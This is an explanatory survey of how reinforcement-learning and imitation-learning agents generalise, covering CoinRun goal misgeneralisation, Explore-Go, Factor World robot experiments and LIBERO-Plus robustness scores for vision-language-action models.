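CoinRun is a platform game in the Procgen suite. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original design, in which the character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them with the coin placed at random in accessible spots. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

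In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right. The random policy did so well because the coin often lies on the way. The difference is much larger than the sampling error of about 0.3 points, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

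Their proprietary method raised the figure to 71.70%, but this was not zero-shot. After a person chose between two candidate goals, the agent trained further on levels with moved coins, using a reward the method had inferred.

Recolouring the coin alone would not have exposed the fault. An agent that always runs right would still have collected a blue coin at the right-hand end, so it would have seemed invariant to the coin's colour when it was actually ignoring the coin. New scenery might have lowered the score, but only by making it harder for the agent to reach the end of the level.

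Two further experiments by Langosco and colleagues show what the agents had learned instead. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In the first experiment, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the second, the character could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall. Both used the same convolutional encoder, so the agent's behaviour alone does not show what its representation contains.

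### How much variation is enough

In CoinRun, the fault became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also enabled an agent to handle coins in any position. The fault was harder to remove in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese in the top-right corner, then widened the region where it could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

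*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare counterexamples may not help. Suppose the cheese is away from the usual corner in 2% of training levels and returns range from 0 to 1. The average return of a policy that always goes to the corner is then at most 0.02 below the optimum, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum can end with this policy.

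In their own corner maze, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the levels had the cheese outside the corner. In another maze, where the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general threshold. These agents received each maze as a grid of yes-or-no values, not as a picture, so unfamiliar colours or textures cannot explain their failures.

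Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training levels by regret, the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent earned. For an agent that always goes to the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it is elsewhere, so this method replays levels with the cheese elsewhere more often. In the corner maze, every version worked even when only 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret poorly.

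Some tests with new objects have no single correct answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which is a mistake only if the designer wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or two different objects in successive stages, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent. When each agent's preferences were summarised as one score per object, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result, so which cue matters more probably depends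 on the particular shapes and colours. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, so an agent's latest training goal is not enough to predict its choices.

### Reachable and unreachable states

An agent may have visited a new starting state during training even though no training episode began there. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it from a training start. They treat everything the agent observes as part of the state, so a new wall colour also produces unreachable states, even though only the observation has changed.

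| Change to the T-shaped maze | Kind of variation | Reachable in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts in the right-hand cell | State | Yes, by walking there |
| Cheese lies in the right-hand cell | State | No, the agent cannot move it |
| Green walls | Observation | No, the agent cannot repaint them |

A lookup table with the best action for every reachable state would pass any test that starts in one of those states. Such a test therefore measures how thoroughly the agent explored and learned from its training environments, and the agent can pass it without generalising to anything unseen. This may be why the CausalWorld agents coped with new block positions but not with new goals.

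### Exploration as data augmentation

Training on more reachable states can also help with unreachable ones. Weltevrede and colleagues show this with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is at the centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts on a different arm and the background has a different colour. On the four shortest routes, colour perfectly predicts the best action, so the background might be red whenever the agent should move down.

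The ends of the arms are connected, so the agent can explore the other arms while the background stays red. Over all reachable states, each colour occurs equally often with each of the four directions, so colour alone predicts the best action only 25% of the time. An agent trained on all these states has to use its position instead of colour.

For this reason, Weltevrede and colleagues liken the extra states to data augmentation. Where "down" is correct, the agent now sees four versions of the state that differ only in background colour. The agent finds these versions by moving around, whereas image augmentation, covered later, produces them by editing pixels and requires the designer to decide which edits leave the right action unchanged.

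Their method, Explore-Go, adds an exploration phase to each training episode:

1. The agent explores for a random number of steps, ignoring rewards.
2. The place where it ends up becomes the start of the episode.
3. The agent learns only from the steps that follow.

In the cross-shaped grid, exploration consisted of up to eight random moves. Ordinary PPO solved the training tasks but did not reliably generalise to a new background colour. PPO with Explore-Go did significantly better over 100 training runs. Changing the states in which the agent practised therefore improved its robustness to an observation-level change.

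Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues tested the idea on a harder problem called Four Rooms in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2026). The agent must reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, and its starting position, the goal and the doorways vary. The game comes from MiniGrid, which Kirk and colleagues list as varying only the state. The agents trained on 200 arrangements and were tested on 200 unreachable ones, where the combination of doorways and goal was new. Over 20 training runs, Explore-Go improved test returns for both PPO and DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from stored experience. With PPO, test returns improved even though training returns were lower.

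### The cost in value accuracy

The extra states help less if the agent learns the wrong values for them. DQN estimates the value of a move as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. Suppose a random move takes the agent to a cell from which the best route earns a reward of 1 on the third step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best next move is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the random move is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. If the agent has never tried that next move and estimates its value at 0.2, it learns a value of only 0.18 for the random move. To fit such errors, the network may rely on new accidental patterns, such as combinations of colour and position.

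Weltevrede and colleagues measured this drawback in Four Rooms, where they could calculate the optimal values exactly. When they added a small share of random moves to DQN's stored experience, training returns hardly changed and test returns rose slightly, but the value error increased. This error is the difference between learned and optimal values, averaged over the states of the training arrangements.

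Explore-Go avoids much of this problem because the agent tries to solve the task from each new starting point and so learns the value of its own choices. It had lower value error and better test returns than a method that explored throughout training, even though that method covered a larger share of the possible moves. The comparison also counted Explore-Go's exploration steps, so its agents learned from less data. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate the effect of value accuracy, since the methods also train on different states.

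Explore-Go also improved test returns in a first-person maze from ViZDoom, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Most tasks in these experiments involve reaching a particular state, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of task.

### What Procgen scores can show

The 2024 study also tried Explore-Go on Procgen, with 200 training levels and five training runs per game. Its test scores did not differ significantly from PPO's in 11 of the 16 games, while they appeared better in three and slightly worse in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that the exploration phase did not produce varied enough starting points. In the three games that seemed to improve, other objects move by themselves, so even an agent that stays still meets different states.

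*DRED* (2024) describes how Procgen levels can differ in visual design, routes and where objects start. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether Explore-Go helped with new images or new states. The scores still measure how well an agent handles both kinds of change together, and they allow a fair comparison of two agents on the same levels. They also reveal when an agent depends on particular training levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order became competent at the first several, but did very poorly when the order was random. They may have memorised routes like the agent in the T-shaped maze, or used the artwork to recognise each level and recall what to do there.

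If a feature is the same in every training and test level, a high test score doesn't show that an agent could handle a change in that feature. In standard CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that ignores it can score as well as one that looks for it.

*C-Procgen* (2023) adds adjustable settings to all 16 games, such as the number of lanes to cross in *Leaper*. An experimenter can use them to change the layout deliberately, but must also keep the artwork fixed to measure the effect of layout alone.

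## Lighting, textures and camera position on a real robot arm

A simulator can change how a scene looks without changing anything else. With a physical robot, an experimenter has to pin up patterned paper, switch on different lamps and put the objects back by hand. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) made these physical changes one factor at a time, then ran a larger version of the study in simulation (*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*).

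### A robot that imitates people

Their robot has a wheeled base, one arm with a two-fingered gripper, and cameras in its head. It stands at a cabinet with several objects on top, and an instruction such as "pick pepsi can" names the one to pick up. The policy receives the instruction and the last six camera images, and outputs movements of the arm, gripper and base.

This policy learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so its training used no reward. It learned to predict what a person would do next from more than 115,000 demonstrations that people had recorded with the robots. The demonstrations covered 13 skills, over 100 objects, three tables and three locations.

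The question about perception still applies, because the version of the theorem about induced state policies that covers policies with memory holds however the policy was trained. If new paper on the wall lowers the success rate, the policy is responding differently to the new images.

The drop in performance may not be the same size for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Like the DMC-VB agents that imitated an expert, this policy may have few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. An agent that learns by trial and error makes such mistakes during training and can practise correcting them.

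### Success rates for each change

Xie and colleagues tested two new lighting conditions, three new sets of distractor objects, three new papers on the wall behind the cabinet, three on the cabinet top, and two new directions for the robot's head. In each condition, the robot made two attempts at each of six objects, for a total of 12 trials. They shuffled the objects between trials, so every condition, including the unchanged one, contains some state-level variation.

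The counts in the table are inferred from published percentages. For example, 52.8% is not possible with 12 trials, but it matches 19 successes in 36, or three papers with 12 trials each. This is consistent with the study's total of 1,440 trials, which equals 20 conditions × 12 trials × 6 versions of the policy. The intervals are approximate 95% intervals that treat all trials as independent.

| Change | Success | Count | Rough interval |
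|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 11 of 12 | 65–99% |
| New background (wall) | 88.9% | 32 of 36 | 75–96% |
| New lighting | 83.3% | 20 of 24 | 64–93% |
| New distractor objects | 80.6% | 29 of 36 | 65–90% |
| New table texture | 52.8% | 19 of 36 | 37–68% |
| New camera direction | 45.8% | 11 of 24 | 28–65% |

The results fall into two groups, with table texture and camera direction well below the rest. If either texture or camera direction were as hard as background, a difference from background as large as the one observed would arise by chance only once or twice in 1,000 such experiments. The evidence for the other differences between the two groups is weaker. Differences that large would arise by chance one to three times in 100, and they would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

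The order within each group could easily be due to chance. These trials don't show that lighting is easier than distractors, or that a new camera direction is harder than a new table texture. They also don't show that new distractors do harm, because the unchanged condition has only 12 trials.

The intervals also cover only the conditions that Xie and colleagues tried. If one of the three papers used on the table caused most of the failures there, another three might give a very different average.

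Most of these changes are almost purely observation-level, including the turned head if the arm commands don't depend on the camera. The distractors are an exception wherever the gripper can bump into them. Small physical effects, such as paper slipping under a can, also can't be ruled out without an exact action-replay check.

### The same paper on the wall and on the table

Xie and colleagues used the same patterned paper for the wall and the table. The robot succeeded in 32 of 36 trials with the paper on the wall and 19 of 36 with it on the table, so the effect of the unfamiliar pattern depended on where it appeared.

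One explanation is that the policy relies mainly on the part of the image around the object, since the wall contains no information about where to close the gripper. The robot has to find the edge of a can against the table and judge how far away the gripper is, and a busy pattern on the table can interfere with both.

Another possible explanation is the training data. Xie and colleagues note that the demonstrations contain many different backgrounds but only three tables, so the policy may have learned to ignore the wall. Similarly, the KAGE-Bench agents coped with new backgrounds only if they had trained with scenery.

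The simulated experiments help to separate the two explanations, because each simulated training environment has its own table texture and its own background. In simulation, backgrounds were no longer the easiest factor and caused larger gaps than distractors or lighting, which supports the explanation based on training data. But new table textures were still harder than new backgrounds, so the position of the pattern probably matters too. A more direct test would blank out one region of the image at a time and measure how much the chosen action changes.

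### Sorting the factors in Factor World

The simulated benchmark, *Factor World*, has 19 manipulation tasks and 11 adjustable factors. Xie and colleagues used three of them: moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and opening a door. Scripted experts with access to the exact object positions supplied the demonstrations. The policies received 84-by-84-pixel images, the gripper's position and the distance between its fingers.

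The 11 factors are not all of one kind.

| Factor | Kind of variation | In the main comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Observation | Yes |
| Object texture | Observation | Yes |
| Table texture | Observation | Yes |
| Background texture | Observation | Yes |
| Camera position | Observation | Yes |
| Distractor objects | Observation, unless the arm can touch them | Yes |
| Table position | State | Yes |
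| Object position | State | No, it varied in every episode |
| Starting pose of the arm | State | No |
| Object size | Dynamics, and the image changes too | No |
| Object shape | Dynamics, and the image changes too | No |

Unlike the other factors in the main comparison, table position changes how the arm must move as well as what the camera sees. If the table is 2 cm higher, the gripper has to stop 2 cm sooner, so a generalisation gap for this factor can't be attributed to perception alone. Gao and colleagues, whose robotics taxonomy appeared earlier, also class surface height as both visual and behavioural.

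New table positions were about as hard as new table textures, and new object textures about as hard as new camera positions. The sizes of these changes are not comparable, so the results don't show that state-level and observation-level changes are equally difficult. The table moved by at most 2.5 cm in each direction in this test, while the textures came from a collection of 162 images, half of them reserved for testing. When Xie and colleagues widened the range of camera and table positions from 2.5 to 5 to 7.5 cm in each direction, the gap roughly doubled, so a different range could have made table position the hardest factor or the easiest.

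*KitchenShift*, an earlier simulated benchmark, also mixed the two kinds of change. Xing, Gupta and colleagues trained imitation policies on images of a multi-stage kitchen task and tested them without further training. The policies performed poorly under both visual changes, such as new lighting or a new camera view, and changes to the state, such as an object turned to face another way. KitchenShift has seven factors with fewer than ten settings each, compared with more than 100 per factor in Factor World.

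### More training environments

In Factor World, each training environment has a randomly chosen value for every factor. Xie and colleagues trained policies on 5, 20, 50 or 100 such environments, then tested them on 100 new values of each factor, changing one factor at a time. They averaged the results over the three tasks and five random seeds.

The largest gap for any factor fell from about 0.4 with five training environments to below 0.1 with 100. A gap of 0.4 means, for example, that success drops from 90% to 50%. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The block-moving task had 2,000, so each environment supplied 400 when there were five environments and 20 when there were 100. More variety therefore helped even though the policy had fewer demonstrations from each environment.

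A generalisation gap can shrink because training performance falls, as it did when Hansen and Wang's agents trained on random colours. Some Factor World policies also became slightly worse in their training environments as the number of those environments rose. But success in the changed environments increased, so most of the reduction in the gap came from better generalisation. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks might fit the varied environments without losing training performance.

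All the factors varied together across the training environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one needs to vary. For example, training might require a hundred table textures but fewer lighting conditions.

The real robot's training data allow a rougher test of whether variety helps. Only about 40,000 of the demonstrations (35.2%) came from the same setting as the tests. The rest showed different skills, such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser, in different places. A policy trained without the rest did about as well on the unchanged tasks as one trained on all the demonstrations, but worse under every kind of change.

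Xie and colleagues then trained a policy on a random sample of about 40,000 demonstrations from the full collection, of which only some 14,000 would have come from the test setting. Under most changes, it did about as well as the policy trained on 40,000 demonstrations from the test setting alone. The main exception was new distractors, where it succeeded in 44.4% of trials, compared with 75.0% for the other policy. A policy may need more practice specifically at picking out the named object among unfamiliar ones. The additional demonstrations also contain new movements and situations, so their benefit may not come from visual variety alone.

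### Cropping and pretrained encoders

The robot results in the table above come from a policy trained on images with random cropping and random photometric changes (to brightness, contrast and saturation). Xie and colleagues also trained versions with only one of these two alterations, or neither.

Cropping helped most with new camera directions and new table textures. A crop shifts the whole picture, which would explain why it helps when the camera is turned. That improvement also shows that images from the new direction contain useful information that the policy without cropping could not exploit. No policy was trained on the new views for comparison, so it is unknown how much more a policy could extract from them.

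Xie and colleagues were surprised that cropping helped with table textures. Perhaps it stops the policy from tying its movements to a particular patch of table at a particular place in the image. Photometric changes also helped with table textures, as one would expect.

In simulation, they also replaced the policy's own encoder with either R3M, pretrained on videos of people, or CLIP, pretrained on images paired with text. Both performed well in the training environments but had large generalisation gaps for many factors. CLIP did better than an encoder trained from scratch when objects had new textures, while R3M transferred well only to new distractors. Data from robots doing other tasks had helped the real policy under every change, so the kind of pretraining data may matter more than the number of images.

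### Whether two changes compound

Xie and colleagues also made two changes at once. On the real robot, they combined new table textures with new distractors, and then with new backgrounds. If each change removed its own share of successes independently, table texture and distractors together would leave

91.7% × (52.8 / 91.7) × (80.6 / 91.7) = 46%

| Added to the new table texture | Texture alone | Expected if independent | Observed |
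|---|---|---|---|
| New distractors | 52.8% | 46% | 50.0% (18 of 36) |
| New background | 52.8% | 51% | 55.6% (20 of 36) |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the second change made the task no harder. But 18 successes in 36 runs gives a rough interval of 34% to 66%, which is consistent with no added harm, independent losses, or something considerably worse than either. Telling 53% from 46% reliably would take several hundred trials per condition. The rate expected from independent losses is also uncertain, because it depends on the 12 unchanged trials. If the true unchanged rate were 85%, independent losses would predict exactly the success rate the robot achieved with new distractors.

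The simulated evidence is stronger. For all 21 pairs of the seven factors, Xie and colleagues calculated

(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B)

where P_A and P_B are the success rates under each change alone and P_AB is the rate under both. A value of zero means that the pair is exactly as hard as the harder change by itself. For 16 pairs the result was between −6% and 6%. In two of the other five, adding distractors to new lighting or to new object textures actually made the task easier than the harder change alone.

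Xie and colleagues' measure has a different baseline from the one Stone and colleagues used for the Distracting Control Suite, where the combined score fell below the product of the separate ratios. If two changes are independent, Xie and colleagues' measure equals minus the share of successes lost to the easier change. If that share is 20%, independent changes would give −20%, and a result near zero is clearly milder than independence. If it is 4%, they would give −4%, which is inside the 6% band. Some of the 16 pairs may therefore fit independent losses as well as they fit no compounding.

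The baselines don't explain the whole disagreement, however. At the easy dynamic level, the best of Stone and colleagues' agents kept 0.80 of its score under the hardest single change and 0.42 under all three, which would be −48% on Xie and colleagues' measure. But that comparison involves three changes instead of two, and Stone and colleagues' agents trained with all the changes present, so their low combined scores partly reflect slow learning. Xie and colleagues' policies were tested on the new values only after they had learned their tasks without them.

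A newer simulated study had a similar test procedure to Xie and colleagues' and got the opposite result. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested an imitation-trained policy on pairs drawn from six kinds of change, with 2,000 trials for each condition. They define a compositionality gap as a covariance between the two changes among successful trials. Writing s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for one change alone, and s₁₁ for both, the definition simplifies to

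Δ = (s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

Δ is negative exactly when the combined success rate is below the product of the separate ratios, which is the same criterion Stone and colleagues use. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative gaps. The same formula gives very slightly positive values for the two real-robot pairs, but there were so few trials that even the sign is uncertain.

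Training on the changes can't explain this result, because they appeared only in the test. The choice of changes may matter. Fei and colleagues' pairs include camera moves and new starting poses for the arm, which are among the most harmful changes in their study, whereas the two real-robot pairs each combine a severe change with a fairly mild one.

Success rates alone can't show that the policy's representation entangles the different factors, though Fei and colleagues take the negative gaps as a sign that it does. Suppose a gripper can miss the centre of a cup by up to 2 cm and still grasp it. New lighting shifts the policy's aim by 1.5 cm, and a moved camera shifts it by another 1.5 cm in the same direction. The robot still grasps the cup under either change alone, so the product rule predicts 100% success under both. But the two shifts add up to a 3 cm error, so the robot misses every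 time even though there is no entanglement.

How changes combine also affects how much data a robot needs. Five factors with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but an experimenter who varies one factor at a time from a common starting point can include every value with only 16. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether policies could handle the combinations left out. On a real robot, a policy trained on data collected according to such a plan succeeded in 59 of 90 settings, compared with 22 of 90 for a policy trained on the same amount of data without deliberate variation. Without earlier robot data from other scenes, the first policy's successes fell to 28. The policies had already seen each value in training, so this test is easier than one that combines two unfamiliar values.

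### Later studies of real robots

Later studies are hard to compare because they use "background" for different things. Xie and colleagues use it for the wall behind the cabinet, *Mask World Model* (2026) for the tablecloth, and *RoboSnap* (2026) for extra objects on the table.

A later study also found new camera positions difficult. Gao and colleagues ran 885 trials with three imitation-trained models, using four basic tasks and 55 altered versions of them. Purely visual changes were generally easier than changes that required new movements, but new viewpoints were an exception. Training one of the models on a much larger collection of robot data did not significantly improve its handling of them. Some of the visual changes were observation-level because software recoloured the sink in the camera image before the policy received it, while the real sink stayed the same. The study grouped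 distractors with surface colours, so it can't confirm that table texture is harder than distractors.

The evidence on table texture is mixed. *Mask World Model* tested policies on a real robot with unfamiliar tablecloths, using four tasks with 20 trials each. One policy succeeded in 3 of 80 trials (3.8%). Another, trained with an intermediate step designed to keep information about objects and discard their surface appearance, succeeded in 27.5%. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) found that, in simulation, a policy that coped with distracting backgrounds failed almost completely when the table was a new colour. Randomising the table colour in training reduced the problem.

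In contrast, *RoboLab* (2026) reports that four new table textures and ten new backgrounds lowered performance by less than 5% in simulated tests of general-purpose robot policies on two basic tasks. Robots that learn from images are therefore not always sensitive to table texture, and the varied training data used for newer policies may have reduced this sensitivity. The policies tolerated shifts of the external camera fairly well, but they usually succeeded only when the camera on the robot's wrist stayed close to its normal position.

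## Visual and physical changes in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues tested the pairs of changes as part of a much larger study of vision-language-action models. These models receive camera images and a written instruction, and output movements for a robot. Developers make most of them by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it further to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

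LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with 40 tabletop tasks in four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Several models succeed in more than 95% of attempts at these tasks. In October 2025, Fei and colleagues released LIBERO-Plus, which contains 10,030 altered variants of them.

### Seven groups of variants

LIBERO-Plus includes photometric changes, which alter colour, light, texture or noise, and geometric changes, which alter where things appear in the image. It also includes changes to the state and the instruction.

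| Group | Variants | What changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1,142 | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | Observation, photometric |
| Background | 1,076 | Texture of the room or the work surface | Observation, photometric |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | Blur or fog in the image | Observation, mostly photometric |
| Camera | 1,599 | Position or direction of the external camera | Observation, geometric |
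| Starting pose | 1,550 | Joint angles of the robot arm | State |
| Object layout | 1,525 | Extra objects, or a target object in a new place | Mixed |
| Language | 1,537 | Wording of the instruction | Instruction |

The first four groups should pass the action-replay check. Sensor noise is mostly photometric, but one of its effects, a view through textured glass, also shifts pixels. A new starting pose fails the check because the state already differs before the first action. Rewording the instruction doesn't change the states or rewards, but it tests the model's understanding of language rather than its vision.

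The size of each group partly reflects how easy it was for earlier models. Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 candidates per group, removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, and balanced the remaining subtypes. These steps removed about 45% of the lighting and background candidates, compared with 20% of the camera candidates. The success rates therefore apply to a deliberately difficult selection. Newer models may have a slight advantage over the baselines because their results were not used to make that selection.

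The benchmark's total is the success rate over all variants, so each group counts in proportion to its size. A model that failed every variant with a new starting pose and solved all the others would score 84.5%, while one that failed every variant with a new camera position instead would score 84.1%. Despite these similar totals, the first model would need practice with new movements and the second would need to cope with new views.

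### Scores of the first models

Fei and colleagues tested ten models, whose success rates on the original tasks ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%. The table gives success rates (%) for seven of them on the final 10,030 variants. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at once, and π0-fast is a version of π0 that encodes actions more compactly.

| Model | Lighting | Background | Noise | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Language | Total |
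|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 55.8 |
| π0 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| π0-fast | 73.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| UniVLA | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 31.9 | 69.6 | 42.9 |
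| RIPT-VLA | 88.4 | 91.6 | 73.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 68.4 |

New camera viewpoints and starting poses lowered success rates the most overall, while most models coped fairly well with new lighting and backgrounds. A model's robustness can also vary across photometric changes. UniVLA succeeded in 81.0% of the tests with new backgrounds but only 21.2% of those with noisy images. Even for one type of change, results can depend on the task. Under new lighting, π0-fast succeeded in 37.0% of the Spatial variants and 95.3% of the Goal variants.

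The second and third rows show how much a wrist camera can help. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a robot that also has a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with new external views fell from 56.4% to 10.4%. Its success rate hardly changed with new backgrounds and rose slightly with new starting poses.

Fei and colleagues also replaced the external camera's image with a black frame. With only the wrist view, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. When both images were black, success was close to zero. A model may therefore score well in the camera group by relying on its wrist camera rather than by adapting to the new external view.

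A low score can also come from one particular training run. *ΔWAM* (2026), which presents a newer model, includes a rerun of π0 that succeeded in 61.0% of tests with new camera views and 40.8% of tests with new starting poses, compared with 13.8% and 6.0% in the original results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

RIPT-VLA is the only one of the ten models that its developers refined by reinforcement learning. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT, attempts each task several times and receives a reward only for success. In every group, it scored the same as OpenVLA-OFT or up to 2.3 points lower. The extra training did not help even with new starting poses, where practice by trial and error might have been expected to.

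### Whether the models use the instruction

Rewording the instruction hurt performance less than most other changes did. Fei and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether the models had understood the new wording or ignored it.

In one test, LIBERO-Plus left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in the Object suite, and its success rate fell significantly only in the Long suite. In a second test, LIBERO-Plus named a different object from the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and changed the goal to match. Success rates fell almost to zero because the models usually fetched the original object.

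A policy that ignores the instruction is perfectly robust to rewording, just as the robot that moves its arm at random is to a new cube colour. The models had apparently learned to recognise each scene and repeat the movements that went with it in training, much like the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there.

But the scores for individual suites suggest that the models don't always ignore the instruction. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the Object variants but only 53.2% of the Goal variants. Seven of the ten models had their lowest language score in the Goal suite. The Goal tasks reuse the same few objects, so a bowl might belong on the stove, on the plate or on top of the cabinet. This makes it harder to tell from the image which task to do, and the models may have relied on the instruction but misunderstood its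 unfamiliar wording.

### Scores in late 2026

Several later papers tested newer models on LIBERO-Plus. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCF-Proto, which plans each movement along axes it chooses for the current situation, then converts it to fixed world axes. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) modified OpenVLA-OFT to weaken the parts of the image that seem irrelevant to the instruction. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduced w²VLA, which handles the target's location separately from the skill to perform. ΔWAM learns to predict future video as well as actions.

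The table also includes π0.5, the successor to π0, with the scores that Tsagkas and colleagues quote. The last column is a total recalculated from the group scores, weighted by the number of variants.

| Model | Lighting | Background | Noise | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Language | Published total | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
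| MCF-Proto | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 80.1 | None | 80.7 |
| DIVA | 92.6 | 96.1 | 79.1 | 62.4 | 33.7 | 76.3 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| w²VLA | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 68.0 |
| ΔWAM | 86.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 82.8 |

Two of the totals need correcting. The published total for w²VLA is an unweighted average of the seven groups, although the same paper gives weighted totals for π0.5 and the models from the original study.

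ΔWAM's published total is 5 points higher than the total recalculated from its group scores. The published total would be correct if the layout score were about 91.3% instead of 58.4%. The higher figure is the model's layout score on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, so the total may include it by mistake, or the 58.4% may be wrong. The discrepancy changes whether ΔWAM ranks above π0.5, for which *ΔWAM* reports a total of 85.7%. ΔWAM is 2.1 points ahead by the published total and 2.9 points behind by the recalculated one.

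All five models succeeded on at least 79% of the variants in each photometric group. Their scores differed much more on the camera variants (9.8% to 72.0%) and the starting-pose variants (33.7% to 96.2%).

DIVA improved on OpenVLA-OFT by 6.0 points for camera changes but only 1.8 for changes in starting pose. This is plausible because DIVA changes how the model weighs parts of the image but does not teach it new movements. MCF-Proto did much better with starting poses. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its way of describing movements. However, they compared versions with and without this feature only on the original LIBERO tasks, so other differences from the older models may explain part of its robustness.

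### Robust to lighting but not to a moved camera

w²VLA's scores show how misleading a single observation-level score can be. The model succeeded in 88.6% of attempts at the original tasks. Its success rate fell by 1.6 percentage points with new lighting, 1.1 with new backgrounds and 0.5 with sensor noise, but it fell to 9.8% with new camera positions.

Its policy works in three main steps:

1. It combines a record of the arm's recent positions with features from the camera images.
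2. It adds a heat map that marks where the target object appears in the image.
3. It adds a description of the skill, such as "put in the basket", and outputs a series of movements.

During training, Tsagkas and colleagues randomly hid the image features half the time, which encouraged the policy to rely on the heat map and the skill.

Normally, a pretrained image-and-text network produces the heat map by comparing the object's name with each patch of the image. This method did not work with LIBERO's simple graphics. In the ten Object tasks, the heat map's brightest patch missed the target in all 3,775 steps that Tsagkas and colleagues checked. For the LIBERO-Plus test, they therefore took the objects' image positions directly from the simulator.

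Because the heat map comes from the simulator, it is correct however dark or blurred the image is, so the drop in performance under photometric changes would probably be larger with a real detector. The heat map is also correct after the camera moves, so losing track of the target cannot explain the model's failures in that test.

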